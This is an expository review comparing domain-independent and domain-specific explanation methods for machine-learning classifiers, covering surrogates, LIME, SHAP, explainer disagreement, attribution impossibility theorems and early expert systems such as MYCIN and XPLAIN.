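# Domain-independent and domain-specific explanation frameworks for machine-learning classifiers

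## What makes an explanation framework domain-independent?

A classifier is a program that assigns each case it receives to one of a fixed set of classes. A bank may use one to sort loan applicants into likely and unlikely defaulters, and a clinic may use one to sort patients into those with and without diabetes. Machine-learning classifiers derive their rules from past examples, and for many of them nobody can follow how the input leads to the class. An explanation framework is a procedure that produces reasons for a classifier's decisions, together with the procedure's inputs and form of output. The research field that builds such frameworks is called explainable artificial intelligence, or XAI.

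A domain is a field of application, such as diabetes care or credit, with its own data, vocabulary, background knowledge and users. A domain-independent framework is meant to run on problems from different domains with little or no change, while a domain-specific, or tailored, framework is designed around the vocabulary, knowledge or users of one domain.

### Black boxes, explanations and surrogates

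*A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* (Guidotti et al., 2018) represents a classifier as a function *b* that takes a record *x*, a row of feature values such as age or income, and returns a label *b(x)*. The function is a black box when people cannot tell why it returns the label it does. According to *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018), this can happen because the function is too complicated for any human to understand or because its owner keeps it secret. Deep neural networks tend to be too complicated, while COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use to predict reoffending, is secret.

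A local explanation gives the reasons for one decision, such as why an applicant was rated a bad risk. A global explanation describes how the model behaves over all cases. *Beyond Technocratic XAI* (2025) matches global methods to developers and validators, who care about general behaviour, and local methods to a system's operators and the people it makes decisions about.

A post hoc method explains a black box after it has been trained, often using only its inputs and outputs. The alternative is to train a model that people can read, such as a short decision tree or a list of if-then rules. Rudin argues for readable models wherever the stakes are high, and denies that they must be less accurate. In her own work on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% in performance on a fixed dataset. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Model-Agnostic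 Interpretability of Machine Learning*, argue for post hoc explanation instead. Their example is the sentiment of a sentence, where no short set of rules can handle the large vocabulary and effects like negation. Rudin's case is strongest for tables with meaningful columns and theirs for text, images and sound, so the two positions conflict less than they seem to.

Many post hoc methods use a surrogate, a simpler model that the analyst fits to the classifier's outputs and interprets in its place. *ReasonX* (2026) gives a short code example in which the user trains a neural network, then trains a decision tree at most three levels deep on the network's predicted labels instead of the true ones. This tree is a global surrogate. For a local surrogate, the user generates artificial cases close to the case in question and fits the tree to the network's labels for them, so the explanation holds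 only for that case.

How far to trust a surrogate depends on its fidelity, that is, on how closely it matches what the classifier does. For a surrogate *c* and *n* records, the simplest measure is the share of records on which the two agree:

$$\text{fidelity}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}[\,c(x_i)=b(x_i)\,]$$

Replacing *b(x)* with the true label in the same sum gives accuracy, which can differ widely from fidelity. A tree that agrees with the network on 180 of 200 patients has a fidelity of 90%, even if the network misdiagnosed a third of them. Surrogates with high fidelity are usually harder to read, and *Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026) formulates surrogate design as a single minimisation with a fidelity term and a simplicity term whose weight can be adjusted.

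Rudin objects that a surrogate with perfect fidelity would make the original model unnecessary, so every surrogate in actual use is wrong somewhere, and a reader cannot tell whether a given explanation is one of the wrong ones. She adds that matching the original model's outputs does not show that a surrogate computes them the same way. A surrogate might reproduce a reoffending score well by using race, even though the score itself uses only age and criminal history, which correlate with race. The formula above would not detect the difference.

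### Any model, any domain, any audience

In this literature, words like "general" and "agnostic" can mean that a framework works with any model, that it works in any domain, or that it serves any audience. A framework can do any one of these without doing the others.

A model-agnostic framework works with any model because it needs only the classifier's inputs and outputs. LIME and SHAP, two widely used general-purpose methods, work this way. A method that traces gradients back through a neural network needs the network's internals, so it can't explain a rule list, for example. Guidotti and colleagues give a broader definition, in which an agnostic explainer is not tied to a particular type of black box, explanation or data. They found few methods that described themselves as agnostic in that sense, and chose to use the word for methods that can explain any type of black box. Even the broader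 definition doesn't require a framework to work across domains, because a table is one type of data whether it holds loans or blood tests.

An explanation method can work with many types of classifier without working in every domain. *Spectral Model eXplainer* (Ribeiro, Melquiades and colleagues, 2026) explains classifiers that work on spectra, the curves an instrument records when it measures, for example, the X-rays a soil sample gives off at each energy. Experts first divide the spectrum into chemically meaningful zones. The method compresses each zone into one number per sample, cuts those numbers at chosen quantiles to get yes/no statements ("the score of this zone is above the cut"), and alters the zones to see which statements matter to the classifier's output. It then converts each cut back into a curve that a chemist can lay over a measured spectrum. The method does not use the classifier's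 internal workings, so it can explain any classifier that takes spectra, and the paper applies it to three quite different types, including a neural network. An analyst could group the columns of a loan file by hand and run the same arithmetic, but income and length of employment do not lie along a curve, so the last step would not work.

The Decision Predicate Graph, from which the spectral method was developed, is the reverse case. It works on ordinary tables from any field but explains only tree ensembles, which combine many decision trees. *Explaining black-box text classifiers for disease-treatment information extraction* (2020) presents another method that is general about models but specific to its domain. It treats the classifier as a black box and uses medical knowledge to identify which concepts go with which label.

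The claim about audiences is also separate, because one domain contains many kinds of user. Kovalerchuk, Ahmad and Teredesai (2020), in *Survey of Explainable Machine Learning with Visual and Granular Methods beyond Quasi-explanations*, note that a physician and a staffing planner in the same hospital need different explanations. Users also differ in how much detail they want. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin cite earlier work in which one user found 41 rules overwhelming and another patiently went through 29,050. Paterakis, Castellani and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow*, describe a failure in which engineers hand over a ranked list of influential variables and think the job done, while the decision-maker wants to know how a feasible intervention would affect the prediction.

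In *A multi-component framework for the analysis and design of explainable artificial intelligence*, Atakishiyev, Babiker and colleagues (2020) classify methods by whether they need the model's internals and whether they use the vocabulary of the application. They treat whether a method takes account of what the recipient knows as a separate attribute. For example, a system can explain a treatment in correct medical terms but still give the patient and the therapist the same text. At the time, they knew of no method that adjusted to the recipient's knowledge.

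The claim to serve any audience looks the weakest of the three. *Explanation Navigator* (2026) considers a universally preferable explanation unlikely because different information needs call for different methods. The default audience has been developers, and *MetaExplainer* (2025) reports that the outputs of methods such as LIME and SHAP often lack the domain context that end users need to act. Testing has also been limited. *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data* (2026) cites a review of 381 XAI papers, of which only 5% explicitly focused on a deeper evaluation of the methods.

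Researchers do claim outright that a framework works in any domain, which is harder to settle than whether it works with any model. In *Using Formal Concept Analysis to Explain Black Box Deep Learning Classification Models*, Sangroya, Anantaram and colleagues (2019) aimed to build a "general purpose or domain-independent framework" for interpreting the decisions of deep learning classifiers. Their method uses concept lattices, which order groups of objects by the attributes they share. They tried it on one problem, diabetes prediction. They also describe their focus as model-agnostic explanations for any classifier, a claim about models that readers have to separate from the claim about domains before testing either.

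### Four parts of a framework

Some parts of an explanation framework may be domain-independent while others are not, so classifying the whole framework tends to cause confusion. For example, Kovalerchuk and colleagues call their technique for plotting data with many variables in two dimensions domain-agnostic, but they call the resulting pictures domain-specific because they plot the field's own measurements.

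For analysis, a framework can be divided into four parts. The procedure is the sequence of steps that finds the reasons for a classification. The vocabulary of features is the set of units used to state those reasons. These units can differ from the ones the classifier uses. For example, a text classifier may compute with long vectors of numbers while the explanation lists words. The background knowledge is whatever the framework takes from outside the training data, such as normal ranges or expert rules. The presentation is how the result is shown to a person. Real software often combines these parts, and changing one can require changing another.

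In an example from Sangroya and colleagues, Aarav is 25 years old, with a blood pressure of 66 and a body mass index (BMI) of 23.2, and the prediction is "no diabetes". Their framework uses a domain ontology, a machine-readable description of a field's concepts, in which a BMI below 23 is normal, a diastolic blood pressure under 70 is low, and one over 100 is high. The table shows how each part of an explanation for Aarav could be general or tailored. Its entries are illustrations and do not describe any single published system.

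| Part | General version | Tailored version |
|---|---|---|
| Procedure | Change one value at a time and see whether the predicted class changes | Change only what treatment could change, within medically possible limits |
| Vocabulary of features | "BMI 23.2", or "BMI in the lowest fifth of the training data" | "BMI above the normal range" |
| Background knowledge | None beyond the training data | The ontology's ranges for BMI and blood pressure |
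| Presentation | A bar chart of feature weights | For a physician, a rule with its clinical ranges; for Aarav, a sentence in plain words |

The choice of vocabulary changes what an explanation conveys. If most people in the training data have a higher BMI than Aarav's 23.2, a cut at the median classes his BMI as low. The ontology classes the same value as just above normal. One explanation therefore lists a low BMI and the other a raised one, even though the classifier and the patient are the same. If the ontology had set its cutoff at 25, Aarav's BMI would have been normal. A classifier that learned from the raw numbers may have no threshold near any of these points, so a familiar clinical phrase is no evidence that an explanation reflects how the classifier works.

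The table also shows that some parts depend on others. The phrase "above the normal range" is part of the vocabulary, but it has no meaning until the background knowledge supplies the range. The procedure in the left-hand column, by contrast, would run on a credit file without changes.

### The trade-off

A domain-independent framework saves work and allows comparison across problems, while a domain-specific one can produce explanations in terms that its users know and can check.

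Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin argue for explanation methods that work with any model. An organisation that replaces its classifier can then keep the same form of explanation, so its staff need no retraining, and it can compare the reasons two rival classifiers give in the same units. Much of this argument also applies to domains. A team that uses one procedure for both diabetes and credit writes and debugs the software once and can measure fidelity the same way on both. A common form can also mislead readers. In a small study in *Transferable XAI* (2026), participants applied factors from one domain's explanation to another domain where they did not apply.

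Kovalerchuk and colleagues take the opposing view, calling an explanation a "quasi-explanation" if it contains terms foreign to the domain, such as distances, weights or hidden layers. Suppose a surrogate for the diabetes classifier adds a weighted blood pressure to a weighted BMI. The sum has no medical name, and a physician cannot judge whether it is reasonable. Even the relative size of the weights depends on the units of measurement. A physician can, however, check "diastolic pressure below 70" against the notes and dispute it. Rudin goes further, arguing that interpretability is itself "a domain-specific notion" for which no all-purpose definition can exist. If she is right, no presentation will be readable in every domain, though a general procedure could still supply the content for many different presentations.

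Tailoring explanations to a domain requires domain knowledge, which someone has to supply. In *Vocabulary Aligned Explanations for Computer Vision Models*, Mirhaji, Krishnaswamy and colleagues (2026) explain classifications of images, including images of bees, with rules that experts write in their own terms, such as a green head and thorax, pollen on the hind legs, and no fuzzy body hair. The experts must provide at least one rule for every class, and the method assumes that exactly one rule fits each image. Mirhaji and colleagues state that the selected rule does not reconstruct the classifier's internal decision process, so an entomologist can check the rule against the photograph and still not know what the network did. In some domains, there is little expert knowledge to use. Kovalerchuk and colleagues mention predicting the ratings of new films, where there is little theory, and fields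 in which experts contradict one another.

Few frameworks need to be entirely general or entirely tailored to one domain. A designer can keep the procedure fixed and swap the background knowledge. Sangroya and colleagues describe their framework this way, with a classifier's outcome and a domain ontology as its inputs. Moving it from diabetes to credit would require finding or writing a credit ontology, with its own ranges for income and debt. If that were the only change, the framework would fit the definition of domain-independence, which includes the words "or nearly so". Their claim of domain-independence fails if the procedure or the method of dividing numbers into ranges also has to change.

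## How do general-purpose methods explain any classifier?

LIME and SHAP change a classifier's input, record how the output changes, and summarize those changes as one number per feature. Neither method uses the meaning of the features, so the same code runs on a blood test, a loan application or a photograph. But the numbers depend on a few settings, and settings that work well for blood tests may work poorly for loans.

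### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. It fits a small linear surrogate to the classifier's behaviour around a single case. Suppose a classifier gives a ten-word film review a probability of 0.9 of being positive, and the user wants to know which words matter. LIME takes these steps:

1. It represents the review as a row of ten ones, one for each word. This row is the interpretable representation, meaning the units in which LIME will state its explanation.
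2. It makes thousands of altered copies by choosing at random how many words to keep and which ones. A deleted word becomes a zero.
3. It sends each altered review to the classifier and records the probability that comes back.
4. It gives each copy a weight, which is smaller the less the copy resembles the original.
5. It fits a linear model to the weighted results, using at most *K* words. The coefficients of those words are the explanation.

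In symbols, LIME looks for the surrogate *c* that minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(b,c,\pi_x)+\Omega(c),\qquad \mathcal{L}=\sum_{z}\pi_x(z)\,\big(b(z)-c(z')\big)^2,\qquad \pi_x(z)=e^{-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2}$$

Here *z* is an altered copy, *z′* is its row of ones and zeros, and *b(z)* is the classifier's probability for it. *D* measures the distance between the copy and the original, and σ sets the width of the neighbourhood. The penalty Ω is zero for up to *K* words and infinite beyond that. Finding the best *K* words exactly would take too long, so LIME picks them with the lasso, a regression that pushes small coefficients to zero, and then fits their coefficients by ordinary least squares. In 2016 an explanation took under three seconds on a laptop for a forest of 1,000 trees, and about ten minutes for a large image network.

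Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME's fidelity on logistic regressions and decision trees that used at most ten words per review, and they already knew which words these were. LIME recovered more than 90% of them on average. These were easy cases, because a linear surrogate ought to do well on a logistic regression. If a classifier is strongly non-linear even near the case being explained, no linear model can match it, as the paper acknowledges. Users can get some warning of this from the surrogate's error on the altered copies.

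A user who wants a global view would have to read many local explanations. SP-LIME, from the same paper, chooses which ones to show. It puts the explanations in a matrix *W* with one row per case and one column per word, and computes an importance for each word *j*:

$$I_j=\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i |W_{ij}|}$$

The coverage of a set of cases is the total importance of all the words that appear in at least one of their explanations. SP-LIME adds cases one at a time, always taking the one that increases coverage most, until it reaches the number the user is willing to read. If the chosen explanations already contain "dull" and "slow", another explanation with just those two words adds nothing. This greedy procedure always achieves at least 1 − 1/*e*, or about 63%, of the best possible coverage. (Guided-LIME, a later variant, uses a concept lattice to guide the sampling.)

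SP-LIME needs each column of the matrix to mean the same thing in every row. This holds for words but not for image regions, since the third region of one photograph is unrelated to the third region of another. Ribeiro and colleagues suggested comparing regions by features such as their colour histograms, but left this for future work. LIME's global view was therefore less general than its local explanations from the start.

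### SHAP and the reference population

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, proposed SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations). It borrows the Shapley value from game theory, which divides a payout among players according to what each one adds, averaged over every order in which they could join the game. In SHAP the features are the players and the classifier's output is the payout. Let *F* be the set of all features and *v(S)* the expected output when only the features in *S* are known. The attribution to feature *i* is then

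$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq F\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big]$$

The fraction is the share of feature orderings in which exactly the features in *S* come before *i*. The bracketed term is the change in expected output from adding *i* to *S*.

Suppose a diabetes classifier with two features, glucose and BMI, returns 0.8 for a patient. SHAP averages the unknown features over a group of people called the reference population, so the expected outputs depend on who is in that group. The figures below are invented.

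| Features known | Expected output, general public | Expected output, diabetes clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Glucose only | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| BMI only | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Both | 0.8 | 0.8 |

When the patient is compared with the general public, glucose adds 0.3 if it comes first and 0.5 if it comes after BMI, so its attribution is the average, 0.4. BMI adds 0.1 or 0.3, which averages to 0.2. The two attributions sum to 0.6, the difference between 0.2 and 0.8. When she is compared with the clinic's patients, glucose adds 0.1 in either order and BMI adds 0.2, so BMI is now the more important feature. The patient and the classifier are the same, but high glucose is common in the clinic, so it does little to distinguish her from the other patients. Software can't determine which comparison the reader of the explanation wants, so someone who knows the clinic has to choose.

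Even with the population fixed, there is more than one way to fill in the table. Lundberg and Lee define *v(S)* as a conditional expectation. For "glucose only", this is the average output over people who share the patient's glucose level. This average is hard to compute, so SHAP often treats the features as independent and draws the missing BMI from anyone in the reference population. Glucose and BMI tend to rise together, so this shortcut includes unusual combinations of the two, and the classifier's output for those combinations affects the explanation even when the patient is ordinary.

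Lundberg and Lee also prove that, among methods that give each feature one number and add the numbers up, only Shapley values have three properties. The numbers sum to the model's output (local accuracy), an absent feature gets zero (missingness), and a feature's number never falls when the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much in every combination (consistency). *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that this theorem applies only after someone has chosen *v*. Both columns of the table satisfy all three properties, so the theorem does not prove that SHAP gives the one correct explanation. A survey, *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), also reports that the choice of *v* substantially affects the attributions.

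LIME and SHAP are closer relatives than their origins suggest. Lundberg and Lee show that LIME's regression produces Shapley values if the penalty is dropped and the weights depend only on how many of the *M* features a copy keeps:

$$\pi(z')=\frac{M-1}{\binom{M}{|z'|}\,|z'|\,(M-|z'|)}$$

This version, called Kernel SHAP, weights each altered copy of the input by how many features it keeps. With four features, a copy that keeps one or three has a weight of 1/4, and a copy that keeps two has a weight of 1/8. LIME gives its largest weights to copies that keep nearly all the features, so the two methods can produce different numbers even when they query the classifier on the same altered inputs.

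### Image regions, words and value ranges

General tools also need a default way of dividing the input into units. Sokol and Flach (2020), in *Towards Faithful and Meaningful Interpretable Representations*, list the usual defaults, which split text at spaces, images along visible edges and numerical columns at quantiles. They accept the need for defaults, because meaningful units depend on the user, the application and sometimes the individual case, and so can't be crafted by hand at scale. They also show how much the defaults influence the explanation.

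For images, LIME has to "remove" regions, but an image classifier can't process a picture with holes in it, so LIME usually paints each removed region in its average colour. In one of Sokol and Flach's examples, a network gives a photograph an 83% probability of showing an Eskimo dog. With all regions but one painted in their average colours, the probability is still 77%. With the same regions painted black, it drops to 9%. An explanation based on average colours would therefore suggest that those regions hardly matter. Sokol and Flach repeated the comparison on 100 photographs with eight ways of colouring. Average colours consistently hid the least information, and the effect was stronger with smaller regions. Black has drawbacks in some domains, though. Air appears black on a chest X-ray, so painting a region black could add a medical finding when the user meant to remove one.

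Some of a classifier's reasons cannot be expressed in the units an explanation uses. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a classifier that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", which no selection of image regions can express. Text causes less trouble because most text classifiers accept a sentence with a word missing. Treating words separately still discards their order, so "not" and "good" get separate coefficients unless someone groups them.

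For tables, the default unit is a value range, and a copy scores one if its value lies in the same range as the original. Aarav, the patient from the earlier example, has a BMI of 23.2. If his quartile runs from 22 to 26, copies with BMIs of 17 and 41 both score zero. If the classifier rates thin people as low risk and very heavy people as high risk, the surrogate averages the two predictions, and BMI may seem irrelevant.

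Sokol and Flach recommend letting a decision tree choose the cut points from the classifier's outputs. In their tests on four public datasets, trees produced more uniform groups than quartiles did, using far fewer cells. On a housing dataset, for example, a tree needed 80 cells to outperform a quartile grid with 441. However, they used the true labels in place of a classifier's outputs and scored the trees on the same data used to fit them, so the size of the advantage is uncertain. A tree's cut points would also follow the classifier rather than medical practice, so a physician might not recognise them.

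*When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) compares explanations of one fixed model when a continuous feature is left raw and when it is cut into ranges. The predicted class changed for at most 5.8% of cases, but in the worst condition 94% of cases had a large change in SHAP attribution without any change of class. Mostly, the attributions changed in size while the top feature stayed the same, so the effect matters less to readers who only want the top feature. LIME's explanations changed no more when the feature was cut into five or more ranges than they did between two runs on the same case. This is weak evidence that LIME is robust, because its own randomness is as large as the effect.

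The neighbourhood is also a choice. A large σ includes people quite unlike the patient, while a small one leaves the surrogate little variation to learn from. The distance *D* is also hard to choose, because the same numerical difference can matter more for one feature than for another. Ten points of BMI separate a slim person from an obese one, but one person's glucose may vary by ten milligrams per decilitre between two mornings. Dividing each feature by its spread in the data puts the features on a common scale, but that scale may not make clinical sense.

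### The case for one general tool

The best argument for general methods, in my reading of the evidence, would be weak if it rested on convenience alone.

Explanations that can draw on any word in the input can reveal faults that nobody thought to look for. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell Christian from atheist newsgroup posts, and it reached 94% accuracy on held-out posts. LIME showed that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. An expert on religion would be unlikely to have listed header words as possible reasons, so a framework restricted to religious terms could not have shown the problem. The same applies to a medical case they cite, in which the patient's ID number correlated heavily with the diagnosis.

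General methods also get more scrutiny. Hundreds of teams can run LIME on their own data and report what goes wrong, and an auditor who has learned its weaknesses on loan classifiers can look for them in explanations of blood-test classifiers. A method built for one clinic may have equally serious faults that nobody outside the clinic tests for. In domains with little expert vocabulary, such as ratings of new films, a general method may be the only kind available.

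General-purpose methods also let analysts compare explanations from rival classifiers. An analyst can fairly compare two classifiers' SHAP values for one patient only if both sets use the same reference population, the same features and the same way of filling in missing feature values.

### When methods disagree

General methods often give different reasons for the same prediction. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who used such methods at work. Of these, 22 almost always ran more than one method on a prediction, and 21 had often seen the results disagree. Nearly all thought the raw numbers were not comparable across methods. They looked instead at which five to ten features ranked highest, in what order, and whether each counted for or against the prediction.

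The researchers turned these habits into six measures. The simplest, feature agreement, is the share of the top *k* features that two explanations have in common:

$$\text{feature agreement}=\frac{|\,\text{top}_k(E_a)\cap \text{top}_k(E_b)\,|}{k}$$

Stricter versions also require the shared features to have the same rank, the same sign or both. Two other measures compare how the explanations order a chosen set of features. The team applied the measures to LIME, Kernel SHAP and four methods based on gradients, which measure how fast the output changes with each input. The data covered criminal defendants, loan applicants, news articles and photographs.

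For a neural network trained on the seven features of the COMPAS data, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the features in partly opposite orders for several defendants. Too few samples can't explain this disagreement, because the team computed Kernel SHAP over all 128 subsets of the features and ran the other methods until more samples made little difference. On news articles, most pairs gave the same rank to fewer than 10% of the top 11 words. Photographs produced both the strongest and the weakest agreement. LIME and Kernel SHAP, which used the same image regions, had a rank correlation of 0.90, while two gradient methods that used single pixels had a rank correlation of 0.001. How finely the user divides the image may therefore matter as much as the choice of method.

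In a separate study, Krishna and colleagues also asked 25 people which of two conflicting explanations they would rely on. Participants chose Kernel SHAP in 66.7% of the disagreements involving it, but chose one of the gradient methods in only 7.0%. They often chose a method because of the theory behind it or because its result matched their intuition. Of 14 respondents, 12 (86%) either used arbitrary rules of thumb to resolve disagreements or did not know how to resolve them.

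*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) addresses disagreement between explainers by changing the classifier, adding agreement to the goals of training. *XALIGN* (2026) does not change the classifier. It uses agreement as a practical sign that an explanation is robust, and disagreement to mark regions where an analyst should look more closely. Disagreement may arise there because the classifier's boundary is curved, the features interact or the data are sparse. This is a sensible way to direct attention, but explainers can agree without being faithful to the classifier. For example, if LIME and Kernel SHAP both fill image regions with their average colours, they can agree closely and both underrate the same region.

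Explanations can also vary because of the classifier. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) applies SHAP to different types of model and finds that models with matching predictions can still get different attributions. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) reports that the top SHAP feature of gradient-boosted models, which combine many small trees, was unstable in 68% of 77 public datasets. It also proves that when features are collinear, so that one nearly determines another, no ranking based on a single model can be faithful, stable and complete at once. Suppose weight and waist size carry almost the same information. One training run may produce a model that relies on weight and the next a model that relies on waist size, so a faithful ranking would have to change between runs.

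*The Attribution Impossibility* proposes averaging attributions over many models so that interchangeable features get equal credit. But the average describes the whole group of models, so a bank that used one particular model to refuse a loan would still have to explain that model's decision to the applicant.

### The impossibility theorems

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, ask whether people can use attributions to answer their questions about a model. A loan applicant may want to know whether a higher credit score would help her, and a radiologist may want to know whether a classifier reacts to a watermark on the X-ray. Both are asking how the output would change if one feature changed slightly from its present value.

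The paper treats the user's conclusion as a statistical test between two hypotheses, such as "the output rises with credit score" and "the output falls with credit score". Specificity is the probability of keeping the first hypothesis when it is true, and sensitivity is the probability of rejecting it when the second is true. Someone who ignores the attribution and flips a coin gets values that sum to 1. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that for any complete and linear attribution method, in the worst case over the possible models,

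$$\text{specificity}\le 1-\text{sensitivity}$$

so the user can't be sure of doing better than the coin. A method is complete if its attributions sum to the difference between the model's output for the case and its average output over the reference population. It is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, a feature's attribution depends only on its own function. SHAP has both properties, and so does Integrated Gradients, a popular method for neural networks.

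A model whose only feature is income shows why this happens. If an applicant's approval probability is 0.6 and the population's average is 0.5, completeness forces the attribution to income to be +0.1. This holds whether the curve is rising or falling at her income, because the attribution measures her difference from the average, not the effect of a slightly higher salary. For models with many features, the proof keeps the model's behaviour near the case fixed and changes it further away to give the attribution any chosen value.

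The theorem applies only to classes of models flexible enough to bend in this way, such as neural networks. It does not cover linear models, for which most attribution methods give the right answer. The reference population must also include values outside the neighbourhood in question, which it nearly always does. The more serious objection is that a worst case over all possible models may have little bearing on the models people actually train.

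Bilodeau and colleagues tested this on five tables and three image collections, training ten neural networks on each. For 20 test cases per dataset, they moved each feature up and down by 10% of its range to find the true answer, then checked whether the attributions predicted it. For these small changes, SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to chance in almost every experiment. LIME and simple gradients, which have weaker theoretical support, did much better on some of the tables, probably because they depend only on the model's behavior near the case. On images, every method was close to chance.

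Later work has mostly refined the result. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) shows that for a model with *d* features, SHAP gives *d* equations about 2^*d* − 1 unknown averages, so ten features give ten equations for 1,023 unknowns. Whether these equations tell the user anything depends on how restricted the class of models is. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that attributions to single features can fail even for very simple functions if the features are correlated, and recommends attributing the output to groups of features instead. Forming these groups requires an algorithm or knowledge of the field.

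*Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) constructs models in which fixing one feature guarantees the prediction, yet that feature's SHAP value is 0. Averaging can produce a value of 0 when a feature's effects cancel, for example if learning a patient's glucose raises the expected output by 0.2 when nothing else is known and lowers it by 0.2 when BMI is known. The constructed models show that such failures are possible, but not how common they are in practice.

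Bilodeau and colleagues suggest skipping the attribution and querying the classifier directly. For ten features, and a model whose output never changes faster than its input, they calculate that about 20,000 queries would detect whether a 5% change in a feature can move the output by more than 1%, with over 90% sensitivity and no false alarms. Like LIME, this procedure is model-agnostic, but the user has to specify which features to vary, how far, and how large a change in the output counts. For a loan, the user might raise the credit score by as much as an applicant could within a year, and for an X-ray, the user might change the pixels that contain a watermark.

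## What does tailoring an explanation to one domain add, and what does it cost?

Anyone who uses a general explanation method needs some knowledge of the field, such as which people to compare a patient with or how far a credit score can rise in a year. The builders of expert systems, the rule-based programs of the 1970s and 1980s, wrote such knowledge into their programs by hand, but found that the programs still could not explain their advice well.

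### MYCIN and EMYCIN

MYCIN advised physicians on bacterial infections and the antibiotics to use against them. It used rules from medical experts. According to one rule, if an organism is gram-negative and round, there is "strongly suggestive evidence" (0.8) that it is *Neisseria*. The number is a certainty factor, the strength of the conclusion when the conditions definitely hold. MYCIN worked backwards from its goals. To identify an organism, it looked up the rules for identifying organisms and tried to establish their conditions by applying other rules or asking the physician.

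A physician using MYCIN could interrupt it by typing WHY or HOW. *Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, reproduces a consultation in which MYCIN asks whether the patient caught the infection in hospital. When the physician types WHY, MYCIN displays the rule it is working on, the conditions it has already established and the conclusion that would follow. A second WHY shows the next goal up, for which that conclusion is needed. HOW gives the rule that established a condition, or states that the physician supplied the fact. MYCIN could answer these questions because it kept a tree of its goals and the rules it had tried. It could translate any rule into English because every rule was built from a library of 60 parts, each with an English template. *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research* traces the facility to a debugging command that displayed the current rule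 in the programming language Lisp.

WHY and HOW do not depend on medicine. Researchers removed the medical knowledge from MYCIN and kept the rest as EMYCIN, which *Use of the MYCIN Inference Engine* says stands for "Essential MYCIN". *The Emycin Manual*, by van Melle, Scott and colleagues, describes it as a domain-independent system and lists among its parts a facility that displays the line of reasoning. *A Domain-Independent Production-Rule System for Consultation Programs* (van Melle, 1979) reports that it had been used to build consultation programs in several areas of medicine and one of engineering. EMYCIN was thus an early domain-independent explanation framework. It had an advantage over any surrogate because it displayed the rules that the program was using.

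The limits became clear when researchers tried to teach medical students MYCIN's rules through a tutoring program called GUIDON. In *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, Clancey gives the example of a rule against prescribing tetracycline to children under eight. The drug binds to growing bone and permanently blackens the teeth, but the rule base contained neither fact. MYCIN could show the rule but not justify it, and a student who knows only the rule cannot judge when an exception might be justified.

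Clancey found other gaps. MYCIN tried the rules for a goal in numerical order, so it might ask about alcoholism before steroids only because somebody had entered the alcoholism rule earlier, though a student might reasonably look for a medical reason. The knowledge base also didn't record that *E. coli* is a bacterium, since MYCIN could reach its conclusions without that fact.

Clancey proposed adding three kinds of knowledge to a medical program's rules, and illustrated them with a rule that links steroids to certain kinds of meningitis. Support knowledge explains the link by saying that steroids weaken the immune response and let organisms already in the body cause an infection. Structural knowledge arranges diseases and risk factors in hierarchies. Strategic knowledge governs the order of the investigation, for example by bringing in unusual causes when a patient has a risk factor. Clancey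 observed that strategies can often be stated without medical terms, so part of his proposal was not specific to medicine.

According to Clancey, a good justification often moves up to a general idea and back down again. One MYCIN rule goes straight from a low white blood cell count to three bacteria. Clancey inserts three steps between them: a weakened immune system, a patient whose defences are down, and infection by organisms that normally live in the body. A demonstration program similarly restated each of MYCIN's 40 diagnostic rules on bacterial meningitis as evidence for one or more steps in a standard story of infection, in which an organism enters the body, travels to a site, multiplies and causes symptoms. For the rule on alcoholism, it explained that alcoholics can draw organisms from the mouth and throat into the lungs, and that their resistance is low. The reader still had to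 know how the organisms get from the lungs to the brain's lining. A full account of the tetracycline rule would end in the theory of chemical bonds, so how much to spell out depends on the reader.

### XPLAIN: recording the reasons while writing the program

*XPLAIN* (Swartout, 1983) concerns a program that set doses of digitalis, a heart drug whose effective dose is close to its toxic one. In informal trials in 1979, Swartout had medical students and fellows run the program and ask questions aloud. Some asked how the program calculated a quantity, others asked what its questions meant, and others asked why its advice was reasonable, such as why it recommended temporarily reducing the dose.

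The old program produced explanations by translating its code into English. Its explanation for calcium was that if the level was above 10, the program set the "factor of reduction due to hypercalcemia" to 0.75 and added hypercalcemia to a list. A physician might work out from this that the dose would fall by a quarter, but the explanation left out the medical reason. The programmer had known the reason but didn't need to write it down, because the program could run without it.

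Swartout solved this by having a second program write the digitalis program and record its reasoning. This automatic programmer used a domain model, which held facts about causes, and domain principles, which held methods. One fact was that low potassium and high digitalis both make other parts of the heart more likely to take over its rhythm, which can be fatal. One principle, slightly simplified, was that if a finding and a high level of a drug both lead to the same danger, the program should check for the finding and reduce the dose when it is present. The automatic programmer searched the domain model for findings that fit this principle and found low potassium and high calcium. It wrote a check for each and stored the causal path that had led to it.

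When the finished program prompted for the patient's potassium level and the physician typed "why?", it used the stored path to display an explanation. Low potassium and digitalis both raise the risk of a dangerous heart rhythm, so the program would reduce the dose if potassium was low. The explanation for the next prompt, about calcium, was shorter and included a note on the similarity to potassium.

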